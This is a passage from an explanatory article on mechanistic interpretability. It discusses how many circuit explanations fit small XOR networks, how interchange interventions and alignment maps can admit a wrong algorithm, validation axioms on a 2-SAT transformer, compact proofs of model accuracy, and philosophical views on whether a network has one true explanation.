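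More than one explanation can fit the same trained network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such labellings on average, which made more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also worked in the other direction, from two candidate programs to neurons that could hold each program's variables. Both programs fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements.

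These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because many of the rival explanations are nearly the same. In another of the XOR networks, two explanations differ only in whether one neuron computes "not both" or "not both, or neither", which are equivalent because "neither" is already a case of "not both". Of 56 possible formulas for XOR, four fitted this network, and two of those four use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped.

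Even so, no network had only one circuit explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow them to one either. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, whose weights serve many tasks, but nobody can count the explanations that would fit a language model.

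### Intervening on the program and the network

Causal abstraction is a stricter test than matching outputs. It requires a map from the network's internal states to the program's variables, such that changing a variable in the program has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Researchers usually test whether a network uses an extracted rule with interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to both the network and the rule written as a program. They run the program and the network on one input, the source, and save the value of a variable in the program and of the neurons that supposedly hold it. Then they run both on another input, the base, replacing the values of that variable and those neurons with the saved ones. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the program and the network give the same answer.

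The "neither or both" rule, written as a program, computes the variables "neither" and "both" and outputs 1 only if each of them is 0. If the base is x = 0, y = 1 and the source is x = 1, y = 1, copying "both" from the source sets it to 1, so the program's output changes from 1 to 0. Copying b from the source in Network A gives the same output, 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, the program and the network agree for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

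In Network B, suppose r holds "both". Copying r from the source sets it to 0, but s is still 1, so the output stays at 1 and does not match the program's. Over all 16 pairs, r and s each score 10, and the two together score 11. The test correctly rejects the rule for Network B.

### A map that makes the wrong rule fit

*Parasite Features* (2026) notes that requiring each variable to have its own neurons may be too strict, because a network can spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore use a reversible change of coordinates, called an alignment map, and patch the new coordinates instead of the neurons. This map is often a rotation.

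This freedom can let the wrong program in. Give Network B a third neuron, t = x, which nothing later in the network uses. Then rotate the coordinates so that two of the new ones are

u = (2r + s − 2t) / 3

v = (r + 2s + 2t) / 3

| x | y | r | s | t | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
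| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The t terms cancel, so u + v is always r + s, the network's output. But u is negative only when both bits are 1, and v is zero only when neither bit is 1. If u stands for "both" and v for "neither", the program passes every interchange test. For the base and source above, copying u gives −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, which matches the program's output.

Network B still computes its answer from r and s alone. The rotated patch passes the test by moving information from t, which the network ignores, into r and s, which it uses. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions might activate dormant pathways like this one. Other researchers replied that explanations from such interventions can still help predict and control a model.

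### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
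- Each layer has states that lead to every possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.

The original Network B violates the second assumption. The inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both leave r and s at zero, so no map could distinguish "neither" from "both". Adding t restores the lost information. The proof relies on a map built with complete knowledge of the network, which can send each patched state to one that gives the desired answer. Sutter and colleagues accept that this is an extreme form of overfitting.

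They then trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family. The task was a version of the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, and the algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. The map was a neural network with up to eight layers, and it reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. In these cases the map itself must have supplied most of the algorithm.

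The obvious reply is to restrict the map to rotations and similar linear maps, with which the score followed the model's real performance much more closely. Another safeguard is to test the map on new material, and the flexible map failed on names that weren't in its training data. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but say they can't formally justify preferring them in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some practical support for linear maps, reporting no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so.

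Linearity alone isn't enough, because the map that fooled the test on Network B was a rotation, which is linear. Another sensible requirement is that the map use only activity that affects the output. Removing t would show that the Network B map fails this requirement, because the output wouldn't change for any input. Even good restrictions may leave more than one map, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out for causal abstraction in general.

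### Checking every step

Interchange tests compare final answers after an intervention. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also compare the intermediate states directly. The person proposing an explanation has to supply two translations for each step, one from the network's activations into the explanation's symbols and one back again. The explanation then has to pass four checks, which they call axioms:

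| | One step at a time | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation predicts the network's internal state | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The network gives the same answer with the explanation's state put in | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each check has an error rate, the share of inputs on which it fails. Errors can accumulate across steps, so ten steps that each fail on 5% of inputs could together fail on half of them.

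They applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause. Each formula had ten clauses and at most five variables, so there were at most 32 possible assignments. The model was right 99.76% of the time.

The model's first layer parses the formula. Attention stores the two parts of each clause together at the clause's second variable. The second layer then evaluates the formula. Only 34 of its 512 MLP neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer, and each of them pushes towards "satisfiable". A typical neuron becomes active when particular assignments satisfy the formula, and one strongly active neuron is enough to make the answer "satisfiable". So the model has roughly learned to try out the possible assignments.

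The researchers wrote two versions of the rules for these neurons. The simple version gives each neuron a list of assignments, any of which switches it on. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Rules for the neurons | Formulas where at least one neuron is predicted wrongly | Formulas where putting in the predicted state changes the answer |
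|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

These figures are upper limits of confidence intervals. The simple lists reproduce the model's answers better but are clearly worse at describing its neurons. They probably match the answers well because a set of lists that covers all the assignments solves 2-SAT correctly, and the model nearly does too. Both versions would easily pass the 90% match in outputs that Huang and colleagues required of their decompiled programs, and a test on outputs alone would choose the one that describes the neurons less accurately.

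The axioms still leave some freedom to the person proposing the explanation, who also chooses the translations. In this study, a neuron counted as "on" if its activation was above 0.5, but translating "on" back into the network set the activation to 2. Without this boost, putting in the predicted state changed 13.5% of the answers for the lists and 24.9% for the decision trees.

Palumbo and colleagues also rechecked the trigonometric account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues. The account matched the network perfectly when intermediate states with the same later effects counted as equal, but it failed on essentially every input when the researchers compared intermediate values rounded to one decimal place. Passing the axioms is therefore meaningful only if the standard of precision is stated. The researchers call the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

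### Understanding as a shorter proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by what it helps to prove. They trained 151 one-layer attention-only transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

All of them work in much the same way. The single head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output hardly matter.

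Anyone can prove how accurate the model is by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but knowing how it works makes a shorter proof possible. For example, because of the way attention averages, we can show that the model handles 50, 20, 10 and 7 by checking simpler sequences that keep the 50 and the final 7 and fill the other places with repeats, such as 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 10, 10, 7. An even shorter proof treats all sufficiently small numbers as a group, because they all get very little attention.

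| What the proof uses | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the model, and the shortcut with repeats | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof has to assume the worst case wherever the explanation doesn't cover something. A wrong explanation can therefore produce a weak guarantee but not a false one, which makes this standard hard to cheat. The shortest proofs replaced a head's attention table with one simple pattern. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was stronger when this explanation was more accurate, meaning that the model's real table was closer to the pattern.

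The brute-force proof gives the best guarantee without any understanding, so a strong guarantee is a sign of a good explanation only if the proof is also short. Even a short proof doesn't rule out other explanations that would do as well. The biggest obstacle is noise. When Gross and colleagues simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the small errors mostly didn't add up in the real model, but the proof had to allow for the possibility that they would. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. *Evaluating Explanations* rates compact proofs highly, but notes that nobody knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

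### Is there one true account?

None of these tests guarantees a single best explanation, and philosophers of interpretability disagree about whether there has to be one. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions two published accounts of the same small model, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, that both looked valid but described incompatible mechanisms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has only one ur-explanation, which they define as the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. An extracted explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this account. To show why an explanation has to name real parts, they give the example of someone claiming that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation has a causal chain, but it fails because there is no aether.

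The account of Network B in terms of u and v has a similar fault, because t appears in both variables but contributes nothing to the output. The account precisely and correctly predicts the result of every swap, so requiring falsifiability doesn't rule it out, but requiring an explanation to name the parts that actually produce the output does. *Evaluating Explanations* adds that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that one can't easily adjust them to fit whatever turns up. An alignment map that can fit an algorithm to random weights clearly fails this test.

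One argument for a single ur-explanation draws on the "no miracles" argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that successful scientific theories are probably close to the truth because their success would otherwise be a miracle. For networks, this is a decent reason to think that a model which generalises well has learned something real about its task, but a weaker reason to think that only one description of the model is correct. Networks A and B both compute XOR correctly on every input, but we can't tell from this which neurons they use.

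Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for one true decomposition of a network. They compare networks to living things, which biologists study as ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any level as the real one. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event when they explain a brain circuit, and as an intricate process when they explain ion channels. Similarly, sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide a model's activations into coarser or finer features. Researchers often take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features, but Williams and colleagues would ask which set is more useful for understanding causes, making predictions or changing the model's behaviour.

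This works well for accounts at different levels. "Parse the clauses, then try the assignments" and a list of rules for 34 neurons can both be right about the 2-SAT model. It works less well for the XOR explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which deliberately compares accounts with the same purpose and level of detail. Some of those accounts might be like the paper's example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Others could turn out to be wrong once somebody thinks of the right intervention.

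Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Williams and colleagues that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why, and that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision. But they hold that all the useful simplifications describe the same thing. To them, calling something "the" rule a network uses is a factual claim, which could be false even if the rule has passed every test so far. For Williams and colleagues, the phrase is incomplete without a level of description and a purpose. The three-step rule for names in GPT-2 could then be the rule for predicting which name comes next in Wang and colleagues' sentences, while an engineer who wanted to change that behaviour would need the rule for each head.
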